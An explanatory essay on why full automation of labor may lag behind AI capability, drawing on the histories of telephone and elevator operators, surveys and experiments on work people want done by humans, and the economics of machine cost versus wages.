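A rule can also stay in force while most of the jobs it protects disappear. The law requires a radiologist's signature but doesn't set a minimum number of radiologists. If software let one radiologist check and sign twenty times as many reports, a hospital would need only a twentieth as many radiologists for the same number of scans.

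## Telephone and elevator operators: the time adoption takes

After FAOL is reached, adoption would still take time. The history of telephone and elevator operators shows how long it can take. Machines eventually took over the main task in both jobs, and historians have dated most of the steps.

### Telephone operators

In early telephone networks, callers told an operator whom they wanted, and the operator connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a machine to do this in March 1889. AT&T, which came to serve most American telephones, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919 (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). It replaced its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978, 89 years after Strowger's invention and almost 59 years after its own first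 installation.

A history from the Richmond Fed recounts that Strowger offered his automatic switch to AT&T's Bell System, which didn't reply. Bell's managers valued the flexibility of human operators and disliked making customers do their own dialing. AT&T's tests in the early 1900s also found no real savings and no better service, and automatic switching didn't match operators on speed and errors until the late 1910s. In 1917 AT&T began advising its regional companies to adopt it in large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70–80% fewer operators.

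If a job counts as automatable only when a machine does it better and more cheaply, the lag starts around 1917 rather than 1889 and lasts 61 years.

Much of the delay came from the rest of the telephone business, which AT&T had built around operators. Operators timed calls and wrote the tickets for billing, helped callers who were lost, and passed on emergencies. Callers in big cities also asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't dial until AT&T printed letters next to the numbers. Each conversion to dialing required new telephones, new directories, a rewired exchange and sometimes a new building. AT&T also had to teach the public to dial, which it did through newspapers, radio, cinema previews and demonstrations, and it needed regulators' approval to change its prices.

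Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections can make even a free machine a bad investment. Each of the firm's activities combines a task of its own with one shared task, such as switching calls. Automating either task saves α/2. Doing both the same way, whether by hand or by machine, saves a further β, because the two fit together. The cost of each activity is then:

- 1 − β if people do everything
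- 1 − α/2 if the firm automates only the shared task
- 1 − α − β if it automates everything.

If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, automating the switchboard alone would raise costs from 0.80 to 0.85, while automating everything would cut them to 0.50. The firm therefore has to pay for all the changes together, and it may wait years for cheaper machines or a larger market.

City size explains much of the rest. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual service rises with this number, in which case a city with ten times as many subscribers saves about a hundred times as much by automating. This probably overstates how fast the cost rises, because operators' work depends on how many calls people actually make. Between 1902 and 1937, the number of telephones grew about tenfold but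 the number of calls grew only sixfold. Still, larger cities tended to automate earlier, which is consistent with their having more to save. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some automatic switching, compared with 31% of those ranked 101st to 500th and 7% of the smaller ones.

Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when it changed over. In places that small, the machine may not have been cheaper than an operator until long after 1917, so part of the 61 years may have passed before changing over was worthwhile. Lags measured from the date the machine became cheaper in each town would be shorter, but nobody seems to have calculated them.

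Britain and Australia also automated slowly. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia reached the same milestones in 1912 and 1991. State-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, and in the United States AT&T was a regulated monopoly for most of the period, so none of the three cases shows how fast competing firms would have automated.

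The occupation still existed in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross find that in cities of up to 100,000 people, the first changeover cut the number of operators by nearly half. Telephone companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and other businesses employed them to run private switchboards. U.S. Census Bureau counts show 249,000 telephone operators in 1930, 214,000 in 1940 and 420,000 in 1970, when AT&T had nearly finished automating local calls. In 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics still listed 43,830 switchboard operators. On a strict reading, the occupation is still not fully automated more than a century after 1917.

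The national totals do not show what happened to the people who lost their jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that a decade after automation, women who had been operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or not working. Young women who entered the labor market later were no less likely to have a job, because clerical and service work grew.

### Elevator operators

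Inventors patented push-button controls for elevators from 1886 onward, according to *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series in Elevator World by the architectural historian Lee Gray. An 1891 design had a button for each floor and a call button on each landing. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015) dates the first driverless elevator to 1900 and reports that people hated it. They would walk in, see nobody at the controls and walk out to look for the operator. According to Henn, the public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with driverless elevators.

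Besides being distrusted, the early automatic elevators were unsuitable for busy buildings. They answered one call at a time, stopped level with the floor only at low speeds, and left passengers to open and close the doors. Their first buyers owned private houses and small apartment buildings. In May 1925, engineers at the manufacturer Otis applied for a patent on a bank of elevators that needed no operators, as Elevator World describes. These could pick up several passengers going the same way, and Otis's advertising compared them to the dial telephone. Two elevators running day and night needed four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year in total, so the savings were attractive. But passengers still had to work the doors, and Gray writes that busy buildings typically didn't use the system. According to Elevator World's *The Same as It Was*, buildings kept operators because they still had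 essential work to do and because passengers felt safer with them.

On September 24, 1945, about 15,000 elevator operators, doormen, porters and other building workers went on strike in New York. Freeman (2021), in *Working Class New York*, reports that more than 1.5 million people stayed away from work for a week, some because they couldn't climb the stairs and others because they wouldn't cross a picket line. He puts the estimated loss to the economy at $100 million. Henn describes the $100 million as lost taxes, but Freeman says federal tax collections fell by $8 million a day. According to Henn, building owners then demanded a change, and the industry set out to reassure the public. Its advertisements showed children and grandmothers riding alone, and elevators got a recorded voice, a red stop button and a telephone.

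Better machines arrived at almost the same time as the strike, which makes it hard to treat the strike alone as the turning point. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* dates the modern operatorless elevator to the early 1950s. In 1950 Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, called such elevators impractical for busy office buildings and proposed that operators run them from the lobby by closed-circuit television. Operators told a Philadelphia newspaper in 1952 that automatic elevators would not replace them for many years.

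Elevator operators had less time than they thought. Census counts show 87,000 of them in 1940, 97,000 in 1950, 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970, a fall of 62% from 1950 to 1970. In New York the number fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, according to a union president's figures in the news report *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). The Empire State Building was about to get 58 automatic elevators for $2 million, and the savings from dismissing 65 operators were expected to cover this within five years. That implies a saving of about $6,150 a year per operator. According to the report, some passengers were still nervous, including young women who refused to board an empty elevator.

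### How long was the lag?

The answer depends on which dates one counts from and to.

| Case | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| US telephones | Strowger's invention, 1889 | Last AT&T manual exchange, 1978 | 89 years |
| US telephones | AT&T recommends automatic switching, 1917 | Last AT&T manual exchange, 1978 | 61 years |
| British telephones | First automatic exchange, 1912 | Last manual exchange, 1976 | 64 years |
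| Australian telephones | First automatic exchange, 1912 | Last manual exchange, 1991 | 79 years |
| US elevators | First driverless elevator, about 1900 | Wide use begins, about 1950 | 50 years |
| US elevators | Otis's patent application, 1925 | 37,000 operators left, 1970 | More than 45 years |
| US elevators | Modern systems, about 1950 | 37,000 operators left, 1970 | More than 20 years |

The later start dates are closer to the survey's standard of "better and more cheaply", at least for busy buildings and large cities. Counting from the invention date mostly measures how long engineers took to turn a working device into a good one.

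Several of these lags are about as long as the gap between the survey's dates for HLMI and FAOL. Adding 61 years to 2047, the 50% date for HLMI, gives 2108, which is close to the 2116 that researchers gave for FAOL. That is probably a coincidence, since most respondents don't seem to have included adoption in their dates. Any adoption lag would therefore be added to the FAOL date. If machines could do every job by 2116 and no job took more than 61 years to change over, actual full automation would arrive by 2177. It could come much sooner, since jobs that became automatable early would be most of the way through their lag by 2116.

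### One occupation out of 271

In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), the economist James Bessen examined what had happened by 2010 to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. Many had disappeared from the list, some because demand fell, as with boardinghouse keepers, and others because a technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Bessen could attribute only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation.

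Machines took over a great deal of work in those sixty years, but they almost always took over only part of a job. Automating part of a job needn't reduce employment. In the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the labor of weaving a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose because cloth became cheaper and people bought much more of it. A few tasks that machines can't do may therefore be enough to preserve an occupation for a long time.

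The finding is much weaker evidence about adoption lags, because machines couldn't have done most of the 271 jobs at any time between 1950 and 2010. The survival of surgeons, for example, doesn't show that hospitals were slow to adopt robot surgeons. Bessen raises the same difficulty about a well-known 2013 study, in which Carl Frey, Michael Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers judged that the technology of the day could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountant and loan officer. Three years later, none had been fully automated. Bessen notes that either the judgments were wrong or there were large obstacles to automating the jobs. Three years is also very short compared with the lags in the table.

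The finding also doesn't give a rate for forecasting actual full automation. At one occupation every sixty years, automating the whole 1950 list would take about 16,000 years. That calculation assumes that machines stay as specialized as an elevator controller, which can't answer a telephone or keep accounts. When AT&T automated switching, people kept the remaining work because the switch could only connect calls. A general system could do that work too, and Bessen allows that future AI might automate whole jobs.

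### Driverless taxis and AI in offices

Driverless taxis are at an early stage of the same process. In October 2020, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a service without human drivers to the public in the Phoenix area. Six years later, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in some American and Chinese cities, but most of the world's cities have none.

Distrust seems to be a smaller obstacle for driverless cars than it was for elevators. Henn reported in 2015 that Google's designers were studying the history of the elevator because they didn't want to wait fifty years for acceptance. By April 2025 Waymo's owner, Alphabet, was reporting more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Expansion is still slow because a company entering a new city has to get legal permission, test its cars on the local roads, buy a fleet, and find places to charge and clean it.

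It isn't clear that this counts as an adoption lag. A self-driving car that works well in Phoenix may not handle snow in Oslo, and running it there may cost more than hiring a driver. The taxi driver's job could then be automated in Phoenix but not in Oslo, much as automatic switching made sense in Chicago decades before it did on Santa Catalina. Under the survey's definition, the occupation becomes automatable only when machines can do it everywhere people do.

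AI for office work has spread more widely but has changed less so far. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. In computing and publishing, the share is above 60%. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026 and got a figure of 69%. Estimates from recent studies differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on the firms included and the questions asked. Larger and more productive firms are more likely to use AI, so a sample with many small businesses will give a lower figure.

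Nine in ten of these executives had seen no effect on jobs or productivity in three years, perhaps because people use the tools so little. More than two-thirds use AI themselves, but average use is only 1.5 hours a week. Over the next three years, they expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. Employees in the same research expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

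The share of firms using a technology is also a poor measure of how widely each firm uses it. A survey in December 1919 would have counted AT&T as a user of automatic switching, but the company still had manual exchanges more than 58 years later.

### Will AI spread faster?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AI will become easier to adopt as it becomes more capable. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that companies will find it far easier to bring in an AI that works like a remote employee than to fit today's tools into their work. Such an AI could read the same messages and use the same software as the person it replaces. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, this would remove most of the penalty for automating one task at a time, because the AI would fit in with colleagues who still worked by hand.

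Software also avoids some of the costs that delayed automatic switching in small towns. AT&T had to install equipment in every exchange, whereas a developer can offer a new model on the same day to every firm with an internet connection. AI can also help with its own installation. AT&T spent decades discovering the dozens of changes that automatic switching required, but a capable AI could look for such changes itself, rewrite a company's old software and answer staff questions.

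Competition could then speed up adoption. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies handing their management over to software because companies that keep human managers fall behind. The pressure could be greatest when a firm has only one human manager left to wait for. Suppose a decision needs ten approvals in a row, each taking a person a day and a machine a minute. Automating nine of them cuts the wait from ten days to one day and nine minutes, which is about ten times faster. Automating the tenth cuts it to ten minutes, so a firm that kept one person in the chain would take about 145 times as long as a fully automated competitor.

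Feigenbaum and Gross, by contrast, suggest that AI had not yet had sweeping effects when they wrote partly because new technology is hard to fit into existing organizations. Companies quickly adopted AI for self-contained problems such as detecting fraud, but were slower to adopt it in areas such as health care and drug discovery, where one change affects many others. When the US tax authority began using computers in the 1960s, it had to review the functions and organization of the entire agency. An AI employee might easily take over one person's job, but if it finishes a week's reports in an hour, somebody has to decide who will check them and what everyone else should now do.

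Equipment also takes time to replace. If taxis last ten years and owners replace them only when they wear out, changing the whole fleet takes ten years, even if every new taxi is driverless from today. Owners will scrap a working machine early if the savings are large enough. The Empire State Building's managers did this with their manual elevators, but more than a decade after modern automatic ones became available. Firms may also wait until they trust the new machines, especially where a mistake is expensive and they want to see years of results first.

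The historical evidence on whether competition speeds adoption is mixed. Small independent telephone companies adopted Strowger's switch well before AT&T did, mainly in rural areas where they struggled to staff a switchboard around the clock. But Feigenbaum and Gross point out that competition can delay investment, because each firm has fewer customers to spread the cost across. They cite a study in which cement plants with more competitors were less likely to buy efficient kilns.

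The old lags are probably longer than adoption would take for work done entirely on computers, because much of AT&T's delay came from the equipment in each exchange and the small size of many towns. They are a better guide to jobs that need vehicles, robots or new buildings. Larger firms still use AI more than small ones, so size remains an advantage even for software.

The executives' reports of little effect so far don't settle how long adoption will take, because no AI could have done most of their employees' whole jobs in those three years. Adoption could also start slowly and then speed up. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, the connections between tasks discourage a firm from automating any one of them, but once it starts, they give it a reason to automate the rest.

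## Jurors, clergy and carers: work where people want a person

Most telephone callers wanted a connection and didn't care whether a person or a machine made it. For some other jobs, customers or citizens want a person, and they may continue to want one no matter how long machines have been available. The human-advantage exclusion in the definitions of HLMI and FAOL covers some of this work, and its only example is being accepted as a juror.

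### What the exclusion removes

A juror listens to the evidence, decides which witnesses to believe, argues with the other jurors and votes. The exclusion sets aside only the court's refusal to seat a machine, so the machine still has to judge the case better than people would. Jury service is an odd example for FAOL, though, because being a juror isn't an occupation. Courts call up citizens for a few days and pay them a small fee, so a society could keep human juries forever and still reach actual full automation.

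People want a person in some jobs for different reasons, and better machines would remove only some of those reasons. Some roles depend on who holds them. A jury is a panel of citizens, and an elected official is a citizen chosen by other citizens. A machine that reached better verdicts might be a better way to decide cases, but it wouldn't be a jury. Sport also depends on who competes. AI Impacts' list of tasks includes a robot outrunning the fastest people in a city race, but that robot wouldn't win the race, just as a motorcycle that finished first wouldn't.

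Elsewhere, the customer values the human source of the service. Part of what a concertgoer pays for is watching someone do something difficult, and a dying parishioner may want comfort from somebody who will also die. (A priest's job also depends partly on who holds it, since in the Catholic Church only an ordained man can say Mass.)

Often, though, customers prefer a person only because they expect better service. Someone who presses zero to escape a telephone menu wants an answer, and would stay on the line with a machine that gave one sooner. This preference disappears once machines improve, so the exclusion for work where being human is an advantage in itself shouldn't cover it.

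A single job can involve all of these. Parents may hire a childminder because they think a person is safer, because they want their child to be with someone who feels affection, or because leaving a child with a machine seems wrong. A respondent who counts affection as a human advantage excludes much of the job. One who excludes only the parents' refusal to hire a machine still requires the machine to comfort a crying child better than a person can.

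Some people would accept AI for certain tasks within a job but not others. For *Morally Repugnant AI?*, Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they would give to AI. One academic would let it pick out the key points for a lecture but not write the lecture, explaining, "That wouldn't be my contribution."

### A broader exclusion

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018. The survey, described in the chapter *High-level machine intelligence*, told respondents to ignore tasks "legally or culturally restricted to humans, such as serving on a jury". This excludes whole tasks, whereas AI Impacts excludes aspects of tasks. It also covers any legal or cultural restriction, even where being human doesn't make anyone better at the work.

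| Job | What machines must still do under AI Impacts' wording | What they must still do under the broader wording |
|---|---|---|
| Juror | Weigh evidence and reach a verdict | Nothing |
| Priest | Write sermons, counsel people, run the parish | Perhaps only run the parish |
| Therapist in Illinois | Talk with clients, plan treatment, keep records | Schedule, bill and keep records |

HLMI arrives when machines can do the last remaining task, so excluding tasks can only make the date earlier or leave it unchanged. Suppose machines can counsel people well by 2070 and do everything else by 2050. If custom reserves counseling for people, the broader wording moves the milestone from 2070 to 2050. If the last task is one that nobody restricts, such as proving theorems, the wording makes no difference.

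The broader wording also has the strange consequence that a legislature could bring the milestone closer by banning machines from the job that is hardest to automate, even if no machine had improved. Under AI Impacts' wording, such a ban would not affect the milestone.

The combined forecast of the Americans in the survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026, compared with 2061 for the AI researchers surveyed in 2016. The exclusion probably explains little of that difference. The Centre's definition was also easier to meet in other ways, since it required "almost all" economically relevant tasks and compared machines with the median human. Its researchers doubted that the definition explained the gap at all, because an earlier pilot survey had also produced early forecasts. The pilot asked about computers with the intelligence of an average person and excluded nothing,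 and the median respondent gave a 62% chance that they would exist by 2037. But the pilot also used an average person as its standard, so it doesn't show when the public would expect machines to beat every worker at every task.

### How many jobs people would protect

In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to measure how much work people want to reserve for people. They surveyed 2,357 US adults, each of whom read standard descriptions of ten occupations from a list of 940. Participants first judged whether AI with its current abilities should take over each job's core tasks. They then answered again, imagining an AI that could outperform people at those tasks "at a much lower cost". That scenario is close to the standard for FAOL, so the second answer gives a rough idea of which jobs Americans would let machines take if that milestone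 arrived.

Downes and colleagues report that 30% of the occupations had majority support for automation with current AI and 58% did with the imagined AI, a net increase of about 266 occupations. The imagined AI differed only in quality and price, so the objection to automating those jobs was mainly that a person would do the work better or that AI wasn't yet worth the money.

Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is wrong however well it performs. Participants rated seven statements from 1 to 7, including one about feeling betrayed on learning that AI was doing the work. About 12% of occupations counted as off-limits, meaning that the whole 95% confidence interval for the occupation's average score lay above 4, the neutral midpoint.

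The economist Alvin Roth's blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists some of the scores. Clergy scored highest, at 5.91, followed by childcare workers (5.86), marriage and family therapists (5.64), administrative law judges (5.62) and athletes (5.52). Switchboard operators, whose work had largely been automated decades earlier, scored 2.52.

Even in the imagined future, 42% of occupations lacked majority support for automation. Since 12% were off-limits, about 30% were neither off-limits nor acceptable to most Americans. The 12% may also be too low. Each occupation got only about 25 ratings, so the confidence intervals were wide, and an occupation with an average slightly above 4 would not have counted as off-limits. The percentages are also shares of job titles, not of workers.

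Other research also finds that a minority of people object firmly. Most participants in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* didn't oppose the uses of AI they considered, but most of those who did said they wouldn't change their minds even if AI proved beneficial. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people explained their views mainly by weighing drawbacks and benefits. Appeals to a rule or principle were most common for an AI elementary school teacher, but appeared in only 30% of those explanations, compared with 22% for an AI lawyer.

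The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* advises companies to keep people in morally sensitive parts of a service. It is less clear whether customers will pay for them. Respondents who say that therapy should remain human don't have to weigh that preference against the price of a human therapist, which may be many times that of an AI one.

### What people pay for human work

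In *Struggle Premium* (2026), a survey on creative work, 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people rated the same painting or piece of music lower if they thought a machine had made it.

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether such opinions affect spending. They had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown and gave it to 654 Americans. They told half that ChatGPT had written it and let the rest believe that Brown had. Halfway through, the readers chose how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending. The experimenters then drew a price at random, and readers who had offered at least that much paid it, so nobody could gain by understating their interest.

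Readers who knew ChatGPT had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, but they offered to pay within 0.2 cents of what the other group offered. They were also willing to do almost as many minutes of dull typing to reach the end. About 37% of all participants said they would pay more for human writing or would have paid less for a machine's, but even among them, the label made no significant difference to the offers.

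The ratings and the payments conflict less than they seem to, because people can sincerely prefer human writing and still be willing to pay only about a penny more for it. In this experiment, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer about 4.8 cents higher. A drop of 0.28 standard deviations would predict a fall of only 1.3 cents from an average of about 18, which the experiment was probably too small to detect.

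In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a larger test with 1,025 people. Participants designed simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, while another AI designed games by itself. Buyers offered up to a dollar to play an improved game for at least a minute instead of the basic version. In the first of three studies, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. Professional designers and other creative workers also did worse than the AI.

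Only some buyers knew who had designed each game. If people valued human work for its own sake, the AI's lead should have been smaller among those buyers. It was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer had no effect either.

No game in the experiment was purely human, and buyers learned that the human designers had worked with an AI. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that people mark down art even when AI only helped a human artist, so the label "human with AI" may have removed much of the premium that a wholly human game would have earned.

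Both experiments also involved small, private purchases from strangers. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that a personal connection between maker and buyer could matter more than a label, and that their results may not extend to markets with stars, such as music. Abel and Johnson note that people might pay extra in public to display their values. A couple hiring a string quartet for their wedding, for example, can have all these motives.

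Scarcity can also make a human source more valuable. Buteau's *Lessons from Alex Imas* describes an experiment by the economist Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel in which exclusivity raised bids for human-made artwork by 44%, more than it did for AI-made artwork. Imas's *Someday we will all be artists* argues that origin stays scarce even when quality doesn't, since a flawless copy of the *Mona Lisa* doesn't make the original any cheaper. But the *Mona Lisa* is an extreme example, because most human work is not by a famous artist.

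None of these experiments involved care. People who wouldn't pay extra for a human-made game might pay a great deal for a human nurse to look after a dying parent, or they might care most about how quickly help comes at night. To find out, researchers would have to let families choose between human and machine care of known quality and pay for the care they choose.

### Should machines hold public authority?

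Public authority is the hardest case, because making better decisions doesn't by itself give anyone the right to make them. Leaders of AI companies argued about this in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people.

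The argument for handing control to AI starts with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that they are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. If AI also becomes better than anyone at curing diseases and preventing disasters, then on this view refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical, because people die when decisions are worse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" should go to AI, according to Mills. But he also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

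Rivals objected to the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). Critics also told Axios that giving up some decisions would put society on a slippery slope to giving up free will.

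Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to attribute such a surrender to him. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which might also be more efficient but which people are still right to reject. He thought the Axios report had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Castro suggests the executives' positions may be closer than they sound, and Amodei accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control while building much the same products.

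The self-driving argument is strong where people agree on what counts as success. Nearly everyone wants fewer road deaths, so accident statistics can show who drives better. A parliament also has to decide what to aim for, such as how much privacy to give up for safety, and no similar record can show that a machine chooses better. This makes the word "better" in the definition of FAOL hard to apply to legislators. The most workable reading leaves out the authority to choose and considers only whether machines could predict a law's effects, draft it and negotiate over it better than people.

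Keeping people in charge also has drawbacks, which don't always fall on those who decide. If human judges wrongly imprison more people than a machine would, the extra prisoners are harmed so that everyone else can keep governing themselves. Democracies already accept some harm of this kind when they let voters overrule experts. Whether the harm is acceptable depends on how much worse the human decisions are than the machine's.

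Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is also hard to draw in a courtroom, because a judge who sets bail completes a task by using the power of the state. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026) describes an experiment designed for about 1,500 Americans. It tests how much better an AI judge or weapons system would have to be before people accepted it, with options from 1% to 100% and "never", and whether giving a human the power to overrule it matters. Participants can also change a $100 donation to an organization on the other side of the issue from AI. They earn a 75-cent bonus for leaving the donation alone and nothing for doubling it, so strong opposition costs them money.

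A human with the power to overrule a machine may rarely use it. A judge who had to approve 200 AI-written decisions in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will stop understanding finance and politics altogether. They could then hold every public office and control very little. Actual full automation would not have arrived, because the officials would still have paid jobs, so a forecast of when human employment will end is a poor guide to when people will lose control.

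### Would the preference last, and how many jobs would it support?

HLMI and FAOL can both be reached while every judge, priest and childminder keeps their job. Labor will not actually be fully automated, in the strict sense, as long as people insist on having a person in even one of those jobs, and they may always do so.

The preference for a person could fade, as it did with elevator operators. Children who grow up with patient and affectionate machines may find human therapists slow and expensive. Statements today that a job should stay off-limits to machines forever are weak evidence against this, because people who said they valued human writing didn't pay more for it.

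But elevator passengers mainly wanted safety, which a better machine could provide, while no machine can in the same way satisfy someone who wants a human priest. Familiarity with AI could even strengthen the preference for humans. In experiments described by Columbia Business School, labeling art as human-made raised its perceived value only when people saw it beside art labeled as AI-made, a comparison that becomes more common as AI art spreads. Public offices have further protection because individuals can't switch to a machine on their own. Replacing elected officials would require a change in the law, which the officials themselves would have to pass.

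Even a lasting preference for human workers might support few jobs. One singer can perform for thousands of people, and a country needs only one president. Personal care needs more workers because a carer can give one-to-one attention to only one person at a time. If each of about 340 million Americans bought one hour a week of one-to-one time with a human carer, teacher or therapist, and each worker provided 35 such hours, the work would employ nearly ten million people. Whether people would want that much, and could afford it, depends partly on wages in an economy where machines do everything else.

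Whether these jobs prevent near-full automation depends on how many there are. If near-full automation means that machines do 99% of today's roughly 152 million American jobs, people can keep about 1.5 million. Judges, elected officials and professional athletes would probably fit within that limit, but ten million carers would not. So the jobs most likely to stay human, those that depend on who holds them, are too few to prevent near-full automation. Care work could prevent it, but there is much less evidence that people will keep preferring human carers.

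## An economy where machines are better at everything: the role of price

People might keep working because some customers want a person, but also because machines that are better at every task could still cost too much to use. HLMI and FAOL both require machines to do the work "better and more cheaply", and developers could build better machines long before they make them cheap.

Katja Grace, who led the surveys, drew this distinction before the first one. In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (Grace, 2015), she points out that "human-level AI" can mean a machine that matches human thinking at any cost or one that does so for what it costs to hire a human, and that people often imagine both arriving together. AI Impacts asked in *Human-Level AI* (2014) whether an AI that reproduces human behavior for ten billion dollars a year should count as human-level, though it would not count as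 HLMI.

### Reports and rooms

Under the principle of comparative advantage, a worker who is worse at everything can still be worth hiring if the better producer's time is scarce. An invented economy with two kinds of work, writing reports and cleaning rooms, illustrates how this affects HLMI. Customers pay $50 for each report and $5 for each room cleaned.

| Output in an hour | Machine | Person |
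|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 10, worth $500 | 1, worth $50 |
| Cleaning rooms | 20, worth $100 | 10, worth $50 |

Suppose machines are scarce and customers want more reports than the machines can write. A machine can clean 20 rooms in an hour, but it could have spent that hour writing $500 worth of reports, so each room costs $25. A person who is paid $50 an hour and cleans 10 rooms in that time costs $5 a room. People therefore keep the cleaning work even though machines are faster at both jobs. Because machines are not cheaper at cleaning, HLMI has not arrived.

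Improving the machines can widen this gap. If an upgrade let a machine write 100 reports an hour, and reports still sold for $50, an hour of its time would be worth $5,000 and a machine-cleaned room would cost $250.

Now suppose manufacturers build so many more of the original machines, without making them any faster, that anyone can rent one for $20 an hour. A machine-cleaned room then costs $1 and a machine-written report costs $2. A person can compete only by working for less than $10 an hour at cleaning or less than $2 an hour at writing reports.

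The general rule is short. Let r be the price of an hour of machine time, w the hourly wage, and mₖ the number of times faster the machine is at task k. The machine is cheaper at that task when r < mₖw, so it is cheaper at every task when:

r < w × min mₖ

Only the machine's smallest advantage matters, which here is 2. If people earn $50 an hour, machine time has to cost less than $100.

The result for scarce machines depends on counting the lost reports as a cost. An hour of machine time might use only $20 of electricity and parts. A respondent who counts only those expenses would put a machine-cleaned room at $1 and say that HLMI had arrived, even while people did all the cleaning. The survey doesn't say which kind of cost to use. AI Impacts lists quantity and price range among the details a precise definition of human-level AI would have to specify.

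### Cheaper than which wage?

When machine time costs $20 an hour, a cleaner who accepts $9 still undercuts the machine. If machine time falls to $2, the cleaner can still undercut it by accepting 90 cents. As long as wages can fall without limit, machines can never be cheaper than people at every task. The milestone therefore needs a reference wage, a particular rate of pay that machines have to beat.

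The table applies three candidates to the invented economy.

| Reference wage | Invented figure | Machine time must cost less than | HLMI reached at $20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay before machines spread | $50 an hour | $100 an hour | Yes |
| Legal minimum | $15 an hour | $30 an hour | Yes |
| Cost of living | $8 an hour | $16 an hour | No |

If the legal minimum wage is the floor, HLMI could, oddly, arrive sooner without any change in the machines. If a legislature raised the minimum from $15 to $20, machine time would only have to cost less than $40. The cost of living is hard to estimate because machines could make food and housing cheaper. It isn't a firm floor either, since people with savings or a pension can work for less than they need to live on.

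The survey wording allows all three readings because it mentions only "human workers" and no wage. The instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption favors using wages from before machines spread, because machines push wages down only once employers use them. The reason for asking about HLMI also favors this reading. In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues write that AI would have profound social consequences if machines did all tasks more cost-effectively. Those consequences would begin when machines undercut ordinary pay, well before they undercut the lowest wage anyone would accept.

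Some research on automation also takes wages as given. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), for example, compares the cost of AI with the cost of human work and assumes that competition from machines does not lower pay.

Differences in pay between occupations also matter for FAOL. A robot that works at human speed and costs $40 an hour would be cheaper than a surgeon but more expensive than most cleaners. If the reference wage is each occupation's present pay, some of the last jobs to become automatable could be badly paid rather than especially difficult.

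### Would people still work?

In the invented economy, a fall in pay from $50 an hour to $10 is less harmful than it sounds because prices fall too. An hour's pay still buys ten cleaned rooms, and it now buys five reports instead of one. But a worker whose rent hasn't fallen could be ruined. Economists make different predictions partly because they make different assumptions about which things stay scarce.

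The economics writer Noah Smith, among the most hopeful, argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, expects people to keep working while their share of total income shrinks toward zero. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages collapse once machines can do every task. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks pay could fall too low to live on. None of them concludes that employment must end as soon as machines can do everything.

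| Author | Supply of machines | Do people still work? | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Limited by something people don't need, such as chips | Yes | They could keep rising |
| Restrepo | Finite at any time, but grows without limit | Yes | They level off |
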